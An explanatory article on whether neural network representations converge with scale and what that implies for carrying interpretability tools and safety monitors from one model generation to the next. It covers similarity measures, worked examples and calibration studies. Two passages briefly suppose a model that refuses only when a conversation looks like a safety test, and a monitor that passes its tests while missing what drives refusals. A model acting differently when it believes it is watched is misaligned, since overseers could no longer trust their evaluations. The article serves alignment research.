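# Representational convergence with scale as evidence for mechanistic continuity

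## Why would convergence between models matter for alignment?

Representational convergence is the claim that separately trained neural networks represent their inputs more similarly as they grow more capable. It began as an observation about image classifiers and now extends to large language models. The claim matters to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, because researchers can only look inside existing models but worry mainly about future ones. Most findings about one model will still apply to the next if the two compute in similar ways. Otherwise, researchers may have to start again and may not realize it.

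Mechanistic continuity is the hopeful case in which the mechanisms behind a behaviour persist, with at most gradual change, from one model generation to the next. A generation is the set of models released at about the same time and level of capability, and a successor is a model of the next generation. Convergence is one argument for expecting such continuity, and its strength depends on what exactly converges inside the models.

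### Inside a chat model

Take a chat model that receives the question "How do I pick the lock on my neighbour's door?" and has to answer or refuse. The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, write the step from one layer to the next as

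$$h^{i+1} = h^i + F^i(h^i)$$

where $h^i$ is the vector that arrives at layer $i$ and $F^i$ is that layer's computation. The plus sign is important. A layer adds to the vector without replacing it, so what an early layer writes can survive to the end. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream, and they call the numbers inside a working network its activations.

A model's representation of an input is the vector of activations it produces for that input. "Representation" can also mean the pattern of similarities among these vectors, such as whether the lock-picking question is closer to a question about burglary or to one about hinges. Two models can agree in this pattern even if their vectors differ in length. *Universality* (Yao and Feucht, 2024) distinguishes agreement in similarities from agreement in the vectors themselves.

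Suppose that somewhere in a model's middle layers, the activations for harmful requests lie further along a certain direction than those for harmless ones. This is a feature direction, meaning a direction in activation space along which the model encodes a property. Multiplying the activations by the direction, entry by entry, and summing the results gives a harmfulness score, which is high for the lock request and low for a bread recipe request. The direction need not align with any single neuron. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) describes features as linear combinations of neuron activations, and the company's researchers split one layer of 512 neurons in a small model into more than 4,000 features.

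Something has to compute the score. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation, and one circuit might combine "pick", "lock" and "neighbour's" into a high value. Something also has to act on the score. The readout is the later computation that turns a representation into an output or an action. Its last stage is simple: the model compares the final vector with one stored vector $U[i]$ for each token in its vocabulary and, in the version that Lee and colleagues give, picks the best match,

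$$y = \operatorname{argmax}_i \langle h^{L-1}, U[i] \rangle$$

Before that stage, though, further layers weigh the harmfulness score against other information, such as the user's claim to be a locksmith. "Mechanism" covers the whole computation from input to output, including how the model uses what it represents. Two models could therefore share a harmfulness direction but use it differently. A high score might lead one model to refuse, but lead the other to refuse only when the conversation looks like a safety test.

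### Learning from one model before building the next

Iterative alignment is the plan of learning from each model before building its successor. Developers study how a model fails, improve their methods, and apply them to a slightly stronger model. In a more ambitious version, each aligned model helps align the next.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tried a small version of this at OpenAI. They trained strong models on labels from weak ones, as a stand-in for people who supervise something smarter than themselves, and measured how much of the distance between weak and strong the student covered:

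$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

On chess puzzles, training a very strong student directly on a very weak supervisor's labels recovered little of the gap between the supervisor's score and the score the student reaches when trained on correct labels. Adding two models of intermediate size, each of which labelled data for the next, recovered clearly more. The same method brought only small gains on language tasks and none on reward modelling, which means predicting which of several chat answers people prefer. Intermediate models helped where the large gap between supervisor and student had been the problem, but Burns and colleagues doubt that using them will be enough on its own for models much smarter than their supervisors.

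The opposing view is that developers get no second try if their methods fail on the first system able to do irreversible harm, even if they have practised on a dozen weaker models. People who hold this view can grant that developers learn something from earlier models, but they doubt that the lessons will still apply to that system. The dispute is therefore partly empirical, about how much of what held inside the last safe model still holds inside the first dangerous one. Convergence would not give developers a second try, but it might make the earlier lessons more likely to apply on the first.

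Evidence that mechanisms stay the same as models scale has to come from inside the models, because smooth behaviour can hide a change of mechanism. For example, a smaller model might recognise harmful requests by their wording, while its successor works out what the asker could do with the answer. The refusal rate on a standard test might rise only from 94% to 96%, which wouldn't reveal the switch. A monitor built on the wording feature would still pass its tests but would provide little information about what now drives the refusals. Averages can hide even sudden changes in behaviour. If a model handles a hundred kinds of request, and each kind changes over suddenly at a different model size, the average across all hundred still climbs gently.

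### The argument in five steps

Spelled out, the optimistic argument runs as follows.

1. Representations converge with scale. If so, a researcher who learns how one large model arranges its inputs has learned something about large models in general.
2. The convergence reaches from one generation to the next. Models of the same year could agree with each other while all of them drift away from their predecessors. If they do not drift, researchers could translate the old model's harmfulness direction into the new model's activations and expect it to pick out the same requests.
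3. Shared representations bring shared mechanisms. Explanations would then carry over along with concepts, and a circuit worked out in the old model would be a sound first guess about the new one.
4. The shared mechanisms include the ones that matter for alignment, such as those behind refusal, deception or the recognition of a test. This would let developers rely on inherited monitors and controls for the behaviours they fear most.
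5. No important new mechanism appears in the larger model. Only with this step could a developer inspect a successor with the old tools, find nothing wrong, and conclude that nothing is wrong.

Even if each of the argument's five steps is plausible, all five together may be unlikely to hold. If each had an 80% chance of holding given the ones before it, the probability that all five hold would be $0.8^5$, or about a third. The 80% is only an illustration, since nobody has measured it. The argument would still be useful if only the first two steps held, because a developer could take the old harmfulness direction as a starting point and check it on the new model, which is less work than searching from scratch.

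Convergence seems to give the least support to the claim that nothing important is new. Similarity scores average over many inputs, usually ordinary ones, so a mechanism active on only one request in a million would barely change them, however much harm it could do.

### Where the idea came from

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, asked whether different networks learn the same features, individually or in groups that span similar low-dimensional spaces. They trained several networks and tried to match neurons one to one, to predict a neuron in one network from a few in another, and to match whole clusters, since one network may use several neurons to represent what another represents with one. According to *Agent Embeddings* (2018), they found that image classifiers reliably learned edge detectors in the early layers, but that the more semantic features sometimes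 differed. Convergence on semantic features would matter more for alignment, because alignment depends on abstract concepts such as harmfulness.

In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah and colleagues proposed the universality hypothesis, which holds that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. They offered it as speculation, with evidence mainly from a few low-level detectors in vision models. In an introductory post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Strad explains why universality matters by comparing it to biology. Biologists who study one species learn about many because species share cells and organelles; without these common parts, every species would need its own science. Strad also distinguishes weak universality, in which models share only the high-level procedure, from strong universality, in which they also build it from the same low-level parts. If only the weak form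 holds, a researcher would know roughly what to look for in a successor model, but the particular components that a tool acts on might be missing.

Evidence of convergence is subject to a selection effect. Edge and curve detectors are easy to recognise and close to the best possible solution for any system that encodes images, so researchers both expect and find them. Many other neurons respond to several unrelated things, such as cat faces and car fronts, and are harder to compare across models.

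John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis holds that the world lends itself to summary, and that many different kinds of mind will settle on roughly the same summaries, which are also roughly the concepts people use. Wentworth's favourite example is a gas in a box. The gas has a huge number of molecules, but after a short while only its energy, volume and number of molecules help to predict what it will do. His formal notion, the natural latent, is a variable that can be recovered from any single part of a system and that, once known, leaves the parts with almost no further information about one another. Temperature is close to a natural latent because a thermometer gives the same reading in any corner of the box, and once that reading is known, one corner provides no further information about another.

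Burns and colleagues mention the natural abstraction hypothesis because natural abstractions might be easier to extract from a model. Some optimists go further and hope for "alignment by default". They reason that a system that predicts the human world well would need a concept of human values, and the remaining work would be to find that concept and make the system act on it. That last step is difficult because a mind could share the human concept of harm and use it for any purpose. The hypothesis is only about concepts, so even a proof of it would leave open whether models with shared representations also share mechanisms. The universality hypothesis is a stronger claim because it covers circuits as well. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) introduced the version most people now discuss, in which models grow more alike as they get larger, even between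 images and text.

### A proposal that relies on it

In October 2025, Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues proposed a regulation based on this idea in *Position*. Any laboratory that releases a frontier model would also have to publish a small "analog" with between 0.5% and 5% as many parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The laboratory would train the analog on the same data and then on the large model's outputs, a step called distillation. It would release the analog under an open licence one to three months after deploying the large model. Upadhyay and colleagues estimate that an analog with 8 billion parameters would cost $92,759, about 0.1% of the cost of training a frontier model. Outside researchers would develop safety tools on the analog, and the laboratory would apply them to the model it keeps private.

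The proposal depends on interventions carrying over between small and large models. Upadhyay and colleagues explain this by representational convergence, meaning that small and large models arrange their activations alike, so an intervention found in one maps onto the other. They also cite the smooth growth of capabilities with size, which, for the reasons above, is little evidence about mechanisms. All four authors work at one company, Martian, and one of them, Narmeen Oozeer, is also first author of the main experiment they cite, which moved steering vectors between models. Steering vectors are directions that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. These ties don't justify dismissing the proposal, but they make the independent evidence more important, and Upadhyay and colleagues often overstate that evidence when summarizing it.

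They report, for example, that the token vectors of models from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters have almost the same geometry, with correlations above 0.9. They cite Lee and colleagues, who compared the similarities among 20,000 tokens within three model families and found high correlations for most pairs of models. But the correlations were low in the Gemma2 family. They were also low for the input vectors of the Llama 3 models with 8, 11 and 70 billion parameters. Those models keep separate tables for input and output, and only the output tables agreed. All the comparisons were between models in the same family, which share a tokenizer and, Lee and colleagues assume, much of their training data.

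When Lee and colleagues moved steering vectors from Llama models of 1 and 3 billion parameters into one of 8 billion, the effects followed those of the larger model's own vectors in most cases. This is limited evidence for the proposal, for two reasons. First, the proposal caps an analog at a twentieth of the target's parameters, but these source models had an eighth and three eighths, and the one in the Oozeer experiment, as Upadhyay and colleagues describe it, had a third or a sixth. Second, Lee and colleagues explain that adding a word's output vector to the residual stream makes that word more likely, and that because every layer only adds to the stream, a vector added early can still affect the output. Two models with similar output vocabularies could therefore respond similarly to a transferred vector even if the circuits in between had little in common.

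Upadhyay and colleagues' account of weak-to-strong training is even less accurate. They write that labels from GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, recovered over 90% of GPT-4's performance on standard benchmarks. Burns and colleagues used a model of about GPT-2's level, not GPT-2 itself. On language tasks, they typically recovered about half of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the stronger model's ceiling, and nearly 80% once they added a training term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions. The same result can be a higher percentage of the ceiling than of the gap. If the supervisor scores 60% and the ceiling is 90%, a student at 84% has closed 80% of the gap and reached 93% of the ceiling. On reward modelling, the nearest of their tasks to alignment as developers practise it, plain training on weak labels recovered roughly 10% of the gap. The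 experiment also concerns labels, which one model can learn from another even if the two have nothing in common internally.

Upadhyay and colleagues also say that earlier work found a near one-to-one match between the features of models with 70 million and 1 billion parameters. They cite *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), but that paper extracted its features from a single-layer transformer.

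Upadhyay and colleagues list the limits of transfer among the risks of their plan. They note that some behaviours may arise only at frontier scale and never appear in an analog, and they ask for continuing tests. Published analogs would make such tests much easier to run, which may be the better argument for publishing them. Even a successful test would support only part of the optimistic argument, however, because an analog is a small model trained to imitate a finished one. A successor is larger than anything its developers have studied, and no one can distil an analog from it before it is trained.

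### The sceptical answer

Sceptics accept that networks converge but deny that this makes alignment easier. They argue that today's models have similar representations because they learn from the same source, photographs and text that people chose to produce, and because they have similar architectures with a similar bias towards simple solutions. A model trained only on quantum simulations or protein folding might learn concepts with no human counterpart.

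An optimist can reply that the only problem is narrow data, and that a system trained on everything at once would settle on a single scheme. Sceptics answer first that all available data comes from human instruments, aimed at what people's theories led them to find interesting, so pooling it gives a broader view that is still a human one. Their second answer is that physics itself may not have a single scheme. Even the entropy of a gas, a textbook case of a natural summary, depends on how finely the physicist divides up the possible states. Theories for different scales also don't always connect smoothly. Where light focuses into a bright curve, ray optics predicts infinite brightness, and explaining the actual pattern requires both ray theory and wave theory.

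This is a serious objection to natural abstraction as a claim about every possible mind, but a weaker one to a forecast about the next chat model. If that model has a similar architecture and learns from largely the same human text, its representations should resemble its predecessor's, whether the cause is the structure of the world or the shared training. The sceptics expect this too. The two sides disagree about what could end the resemblance. It should survive a new training method if it comes from the structure of the world, but a new method could undo it if it comes from shared training. Developers change their methods often, for instance by having models learn from the results of their own actions instead of from human writing.

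*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a separate doubt, known in the philosophy of mind as the disjunction problem. An internal state that occurs with harmful requests may also occur with alarming vocabulary, and correlation alone cannot show whether it represents harm, alarming vocabulary, or either one. Comparing two models does not solve this problem, since both may contain the same ambiguous state. The paper suggests studying representations through the tasks they serve. For a chat model, that would mean looking at requests that have only harm or only alarming vocabulary, such as a polite request for help with a discreet murder or a novelist's question about a gory one, and tracing how each model uses the state.

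## How is the similarity of two models' representations measured?

To test whether representations converge with scale, researchers need a numerical measure of how similar two representations are. Several exist, and they can give very different results for the same pair of networks. Researchers usually start by giving both models the same inputs, choosing a layer in each, and recording each layer's activations in a table with one row per input and one column per neuron. A language model produces a vector for every token in a text, so researchers also have to choose how to reduce these vectors to a single row. Huh and colleagues averaged them.

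### Why neurons cannot be compared one by one

The numbering of neurons is arbitrary. If two neurons in a layer are swapped, along with the weights leading into and out of them, the network still computes the same function. Neuron 7 in one model therefore has no particular relation to neuron 7 in another. Li and colleagues dealt with this by searching for each neuron's best partner, but this works only if single neurons carry the same features in both models. The second model may instead spread a feature over many neurons. Models of different sizes also have different numbers of neurons.

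Researchers therefore ask whether the two tables agree up to some transformation. A rotation turns the cloud of points but keeps every distance and angle. An invertible linear map can also stretch and shear the cloud. Representations connected by any such map can reasonably be treated as the same, because the next layer can compensate for the map. If that layer multiplies the activations $X$ by weights $W$, and $A$ is the map's matrix, then replacing $X$ with $XA$ and $W$ with $A^{-1}W$ leaves the product, and therefore the network's output, unchanged.

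Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, give this argument but reject its conclusion that a similarity score should ignore all linear maps. Once a layer has at least as many neurons as there are test inputs, a linear map can turn almost any arrangement of those inputs into any other, so such a score is the same whatever the network has learned. They also think a score should reflect how far activations are stretched in different directions, because networks that start from different random weights tend to agree on the directions along which their activations vary most, and because training depends on the scale of the activations.

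The first problem also affects cross-model maps, which are functions, usually linear, that translate one model's activations into another's. Researchers have to test a map on new inputs, because a good fit on the inputs used to fit it may not be evidence that the two models' representations are similar.

### Centred kernel alignment

Kornblith and colleagues proposed to measure similarities between inputs inside each model first, and to compare the two patterns afterwards. Subtract each neuron's average from its column, and call the resulting tables $X$ and $Y$. The product $XX^\top$ then has one entry for each pair of inputs, which is large if the first model represents the two similarly, and $YY^\top$ does the same for the second model. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is, as *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) puts it, the cosine of the angle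 between these two matrices. It runs from 0 to 1. The linear version has a convenient formula,

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries.

CKA stays the same if one model's activations rotate or all grow by the same factor, but it changes if one axis stretches more than another. It gives most weight to the directions along which the activations vary most, so a difference between two models along a low-variance direction lowers their score only slightly.

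To test similarity scores, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten image networks with the same ten-layer design from different random weights. For each layer of one network, a good score should pick out the layer in the same position in another network as the most similar. CKA did so 99.3% of the time. Linear regression did so 45.4% of the time, and the best score based on canonical correlation, an older method that largely ignores stretching, did so 15.1% of the time. The case for CKA is weaker in transformers, where all the scores did reasonably well and one of the older ones slightly outperformed linear CKA.

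### Mutual nearest neighbours

The mutual nearest-neighbour score uses less of the geometry. For each input, list the $k$ other inputs whose activations lie closest to it in the first model, make the same list for the second model, and count the names that appear on both. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, average this overlap over $n$ inputs, which gives

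$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lvert P_i\cap Q_i\rvert$$

where $P_i$ and $Q_i$ are the lists for input $i$ in the first and second model, and the bars count the names on both. The score depends on which inputs are neighbours. It ignores how far apart they are and their order on the list, so besides rotation and uniform scaling it ignores any distortion that leaves the lists intact.

Huh and colleagues turned to the mutual nearest-neighbour score, with $k$ set to 10 and about 1,000 inputs, after CKA had shown only a very weak trend. They argue that CKA is too strict because it counts every pair of inputs, and the exact similarity between an orange and Bill Gates may not matter. That is a sensible reason, but they chose the measure after seeing that CKA gave a weaker result. They also show that CKA reduces to the mutual nearest-neighbour score if it counts only pairs that are close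 neighbours in both models and treats all such pairs as equally close.

The neighbour score and CKA are both above zero even for unrelated models. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that unrelated models average $k/(n-1)$ on the neighbour score, and that the baseline for CKA rises with the number of neurons. Comparisons across model sizes therefore need a correction.

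### Five requests worked by hand

Suppose a layer has two neurons. The first tracks the length of a request and the second tracks how harmful it is, both relative to the average. One copy of the layer rotates the activations, so that $(x,y)$ becomes $(0.6x-0.8y,\ 0.8x+0.6y)$, and another multiplies the second neuron's activation by ten, so that $(x,y)$ becomes $(x,\ 10y)$.

| Request | Original | Rotated | Stretched |
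|---|---|---|---|
| A: short, harmful | (−4, 1) | (−3.2, −2.6) | (−4, 10) |
| B: fairly short, harmless | (−2, −1) | (−0.4, −2.2) | (−2, −10) |
| C: average on both | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| D: fairly long, harmless | (2, −1) | (2, 1) | (2, −10) |
| E: long, harmful | (4, 1) | (1.6, 3.8) | (4, 10) |

All the columns already average zero. In the original, the squared lengths sum to 40, the squared harmfulness values sum to 4, and the products of length and harmfulness sum to 0. So $X^\top X$ has 40 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and its squared entries sum to $1600+16=1616$.

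For the rotated copy, the four entries of $Y^\top X$ are 24, 32, −3.2 and 2.4. Their squares also sum to 1616, as do the squared entries of $Y^\top Y$. CKA is therefore $1616/(\sqrt{1616}\cdot\sqrt{1616})=1$, even though each neuron in the copy responds to a mix of length and harmfulness.

For the stretched copy, $Y^\top X$ has 40 and 40 on its diagonal, and $Y^\top Y$ has 40 and 400. This gives

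$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{1600+1600}{\sqrt{1616}\,\sqrt{161600}}=\frac{3200}{16160}\approx 0.20$$

Another way to compare the representations is to score the share of each request's two nearest neighbours that stay the same. Rotation keeps all distances, so the neighbours don't change and the score is 1. In the original, requests of similar length are close together, and A's nearest neighbours are B and C. In the stretched copy, harmfulness has the largest effect on distance, and A's nearest neighbours are C and the other harmful request, E. A therefore keeps one neighbour, as do B, D and E, while C keeps both. The score is $(1+1+2+1+1)/(5\times2)=0.6$, only slightly above the 0.5 that unrelated models would average with so few inputs.

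Yet the stretched copy has lost no information, since dividing its second coordinate by ten recovers the original exactly. For a rotated point $(u,v)$, the map $(0.6u+0.8v,\ -0.8u+0.6v)$ undoes the rotation, turning (−3.2, −2.6) back into (−4, 1). A low score can therefore reflect a difference that the next layer could undo with its weights. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) makes this point about CKA in general and adds that duplicated features lower the score in the same way. For example, a layer with a hundred identical harmfulness neurons instead of one would also score 0.20 here.

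The opposite error is more worrying for alignment. Take a third copy in which the harmfulness neuron is always zero. CKA is now $1600/(\sqrt{1616}\times40)$, or about 0.995, and the neighbour lists don't change, so the neighbour score is 1. But no linear map can recover the harmfulness values from this copy. Both scores are high because the copy preserves length, which accounts for ten elevenths of the variance in the original.

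### Model stitching

Stitching is a practical test of whether one network can work with another's representation. The input passes through the first layers of network $B$, then through a small trained map, and then through the last layers of network $A$. Lenc and Vedaldi introduced the method in 2015. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, define the best loss the combination can reach as

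$$\text{best loss}=\min_{s}\ \text{loss}\bigl(A_{\text{late}}(s(B_{\text{early}}(x)))\bigr)$$

where $x$ is the input, $B_{\text{early}}$ stands for the first layers of $B$, $A_{\text{late}}$ for the last layers of $A$, and $s$ is the map, chosen from a family of simple functions. Subtracting the loss of $A$ on its own gives the stitching penalty. If the penalty is zero, $B$'s first layers serve $A$ as well as its own did.

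In model stitching, only the map between the two networks is trained, and both networks stay frozen. The map has to be simple, usually a linear function applied separately at each image position or token, because a more powerful map could learn the task itself. To check for this, Bansal and colleagues stitched an untrained, random network to a trained one and found that performance dropped substantially, especially at later layers. When they let all the receiving layers keep training, the results could fail to distinguish a trained network from a random one.

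Stitching ignores any difference that the map can undo and anything the receiving layers don't use. Adding 1,000 neurons of random noise to a representation lowers CKA, for example, but the map can discard them. Stitching does detect when something the receiving layers use is missing. For the rotated and stretched copies in the example, the penalty would be zero. For the copy without harmfulness, the penalty would depend on the task. It would be zero if the receiving layers only estimated reading time, and large if they determined what to refuse.

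The stitching penalty also depends on the direction of the stitch, whereas CKA is the same both ways. Bansal and colleagues found that the first layers of a wide network could improve a narrow one, but not the reverse. The penalty also has the advantage of meaningful units, since a 3% loss in accuracy is easier to interpret than a CKA of 0.8.

CKA and stitching can give very different impressions of how similar two models are. Bansal and colleagues compared an image classifier trained on labels with one that had learned its features without them. CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer, while the stitching penalty never exceeded 3%.

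In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) stitched a network to itself, starting with a map that changed nothing. They then trained the map to lower the CKA between the original and mapped activations while keeping the network accurate. CKA fell below 0.7, but accuracy hardly changed. The reverse, high CKA with low accuracy, is easier to produce. Any rotation of the activations leaves CKA at 1, but most rotations would make them useless to the layers that follow unless the rotation were undone.

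Csiszárik and colleagues also found that accuracy depends on how the map is fitted. They joined image networks that had the same design but different random starting weights. A map trained on the task kept accuracy close to the original in most cases. A least-squares map, fitted only to reproduce the receiving network's activations, often did fairly well but failed badly at several layers. Least-squares fitting doesn't account for the network's decision boundaries, so a small error in the activations can still change the answer.

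However, a good stitch does not prove that the representations match. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) found that in small image networks they could feed a late layer of one network into a much earlier layer of another and still get high accuracy. They suspect that the map does not reproduce the receiving layer's usual input, but produces a different input that happens to give similar results. This could happen if the late layer's output already nearly determines the answer, so that the map only has to find a signal that carries it through. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) adds that training the map involves chance, which can make the results unstable.

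### Matching features from sparse autoencoders

Unlike these measures, sparse autoencoders can help identify which features two models share, and researchers such as Bricken and colleagues have used them for this. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. To compare two models, a researcher can train an autoencoder on each, run both models on the same inputs, and pair the features whose activations correlate most strongly.

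This kind of matching ignores a feature's direction and scale in each model's activation space. It can detect that a particular feature is missing. In the example, the original's harmfulness feature would have no good match in the copy without it, provided the autoencoder had learned that feature. An autoencoder is less certain to learn a low-variance feature, because leaving it out adds little reconstruction error.

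Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, distinguish two things that researchers often call by the same name. Let $E_1$ and $E_2$ be the encoders that turn the two models' activations, $x_1$ and $x_2$, into feature values, and let $D_2$ be the decoder that turns feature values back into the second model's activations.

$$\text{translation: } D_2(E_1(x_1))\approx x_2 \qquad\qquad \text{concept consistency: } E_1(x_1)\approx E_2(x_2)$$

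Translation means that the first model's features are enough to rebuild the second model's activations, while concept consistency requires the features themselves to match one to one. The two would be equivalent if the autoencoders rebuilt activations perfectly and each pattern of activations had only one possible set of feature values. But the dictionary has more features than the activations have dimensions, so different sets of feature values can produce the same activations. In experiments on synthetic and real data, Dhimoila and colleagues found that neither property reliably implied the other. A failed match is therefore weak evidence that the models' representations really differ, since one autoencoder may have a single harmfulness feature where the other has separate features for violence and fraud.

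Some methods avoid the matching step by learning a single dictionary for both models. Crosscoders, for example, sum the two encoders' outputs into one shared set of feature values. Dhimoila and colleagues found that the encoders' features did not match when each encoder was used alone, so a shared dictionary can make two models look more alike than they are.

Even perfect scores on all these measures would not show how each network uses its representation. CKA, the neighbour score and feature matching compare only activations. Stitching also tests how a representation affects the output, but it does so using the later layers of the receiving network. Suppose two models represent the five requests identically, but one refuses the harmful ones and the other refuses the long ones. Stitching either model's first layers to the other's last layers would work perfectly, and the combined model would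 follow the refusal rule of whichever model supplied the last layers. To find out which rule the first model follows, a researcher would have to change the harmfulness value in its representation and see whether it still refuses.

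## Do representations become more alike as models grow?

The claim that representations become more alike as models grow comes mainly from Huh and colleagues. They hypothesize that neural networks with different training data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They call this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In this analogy, photographs and text are the shadows, and a model that learns enough from either would represent the world that produced both.

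### The original experiments

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models that differed in architecture, objective and training data. They measured how well each model's features transferred to a range of new image tasks, grouped models with similar results, and computed the mutual nearest-neighbour score within each group. The stronger groups had higher scores, meaning that their models' representations were more alike. However, strong models may also have more similar training recipes than weak ones do, which could explain the similarity instead.

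Huh and colleagues' better-known experiment compared language models with vision models. Because the two kinds of model take different inputs, the experiment used pictures from Wikipedia and their captions, giving the pictures to the vision models and the captions to the language models. The score was the share of nearest neighbours that a picture and its caption had in common. For example, if a vision model places a photograph of a lighthouse close to photographs of a pier and a ferry, a language model with similar representations will place the lighthouse's caption close to the captions of the pier and the ferry.

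The better a language model predicted web text, the more closely its representations matched those of the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Better vision models also matched the language models more closely. The match was closest for CLIP, a vision model trained on pairs of images and captions, and it weakened after CLIP was trained further to classify images. Language models that more closely matched DINOv2, a vision model trained on images alone, also did better on tests of common sense and school mathematics.

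But the highest score was only about 0.16 out of 1, which means that a picture and its caption shared on average 1.6 of their ten nearest neighbours. Unrelated models would share about 0.1 in a sample of this size, so the agreement is well above chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference between the models.

Missing information probably explains some of the gap. When Huh and colleagues used more detailed captions, agreement rose. Their mathematical argument for convergence assumes that every kind of observation preserves all the information about the underlying event, and they acknowledge that pictures and captions don't. For example, a caption can't fully convey a solar eclipse, and a photograph can't easily convey a belief in free speech. They also expect less convergence among systems built for a narrow task, which may do better with shortcuts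 than with a general representation of the world.

### Why bigger models score higher by chance

Gröger and colleagues showed that wider and deeper models can get higher similarity scores even when their representations have nothing in common. More capable models are usually wider and deeper, so part of the rise in scores with capability may come from size alone.

Width is the number of neurons in a layer. Suppose two models each have $d$ neurons, and their activations on $n$ inputs, $X$ and $Y$, are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. A good similarity score should be close to zero because the models are unrelated. Linear CKA divides the sum of the squared entries of $Y^\top X$ by the corresponding quantities for each model on its own. The numerator and denominator are both easy to estimate.

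Each entry of $Y^\top X$ is a sum of $n$ products of unrelated numbers. Such a sum averages zero, but in any one sample it is typically about $\sqrt{n}$ away from zero, so its square averages $n$. The matrix has $d^2$ entries, which gives

$$\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2 \approx nd^2$$

The off-diagonal entries of $X^\top X$ behave in the same way and also contribute about $nd^2$. Each of the $d$ diagonal entries is a sum of $n$ squares, so it is about $n$, and together their squares contribute $dn^2$. The total is

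$$\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F^2 \approx nd^2+dn^2 = nd(n+d)$$

The same holds for $Y$. The denominator of CKA is the product of the two square roots, so

$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{nd^2}{nd(n+d)}=\frac{d}{n+d}$$

With 1,024 inputs, pure noise gets a similarity score of 0.2 if the layers have 256 neurons and 0.8 if they have 4,096. The score would approach zero if the number of inputs grew while the width stayed fixed, but experiments on large models often use fewer inputs than the models have neurons.

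If two models have different widths, the chance score is the geometric mean of their values of $d/(n+d)$. A small version of DINOv2 has 768 neurons per layer and the 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA has 3,200, so noise would score 0.57. The largest DINOv2 has 1,536 and the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA has 8,192, so noise would score 0.73. Noise alone would therefore make scores rise with model size. Real activations vary mostly along a few directions, which lowers the chance score by an amount that depends on the model.

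Width also inflates the scores of models that really are similar. Gröger and colleagues prove that if two models share a fixed amount of signal and the number of inputs stays the same, CKA approaches 1 as the layers get wider, however weak that signal is. The neighbour score largely avoids this problem because its chance value doesn't depend on width.

Comparing deeper models raises the highest similarity score expected by chance, because there are more pairs of layers to compare. Researchers rarely know in advance which layers of two models correspond, so they usually compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two models with 12 layers each give 144 comparisons, while models with 80 and 40 layers give 3,200. If the chance scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest of 144 would on average be about 2.6 standard deviations above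 the mean, and the highest of 3,200 about 3.6. The real effect is smaller because neighbouring layers resemble each other.

### Correcting for chance

Calibration corrects a similarity score for the value it would take if the two models' inputs were randomly mismatched. Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that each picture is paired with a random one, and then compute the similarity again. Shuffling keeps each model's own representation intact and destroys only the correspondence between the two. They repeat this a few hundred times and take a threshold $\tau$ that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. The calibrated score is

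$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

where $s$ is the original score. Calibration can reverse a ranking. Suppose a wide pair of models scores 0.70 with a threshold of 0.60, and a narrow pair scores 0.55 with a threshold of 0.30. The calibrated scores are 0.25 and 0.36, so the narrow pair is now the more similar one.

To correct for depth, Gröger and colleagues apply each shuffle to all the layers at once and record the highest score over all layer pairs, so the threshold includes the advantage of picking the best pair. Correcting each layer pair separately and then taking the maximum doesn't work. In a test on random data, scores corrected this way still rose with the number of layers.

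They then repeated the image and caption experiment with 12 language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families and 17 vision models, giving 204 pairs. The table shows the correlation between a language model's capability rank and its similarity to the vision models.

| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a built-in correction for small samples | 0.65 | −0.01 |
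| Neighbour score, 10 neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour score, 100 neighbours | 0.79 | 0.79 |

After calibration, the trend in CKA and other global measures, which use all pairs of inputs, mostly disappears. A correlation of 0.45 remains, but Gröger and colleagues see no systematic rise in the calibrated scores. The trend in the neighbour score is almost unchanged. They found the same contrast when they compared video with text, although there the neighbour score rose clearly only with the larger video models.

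Although the trend disappeared, all 204 model pairs remained significantly more similar than chance on both kinds of measure. Language and vision models have some global similarity, but there is little evidence that it grows with capability.

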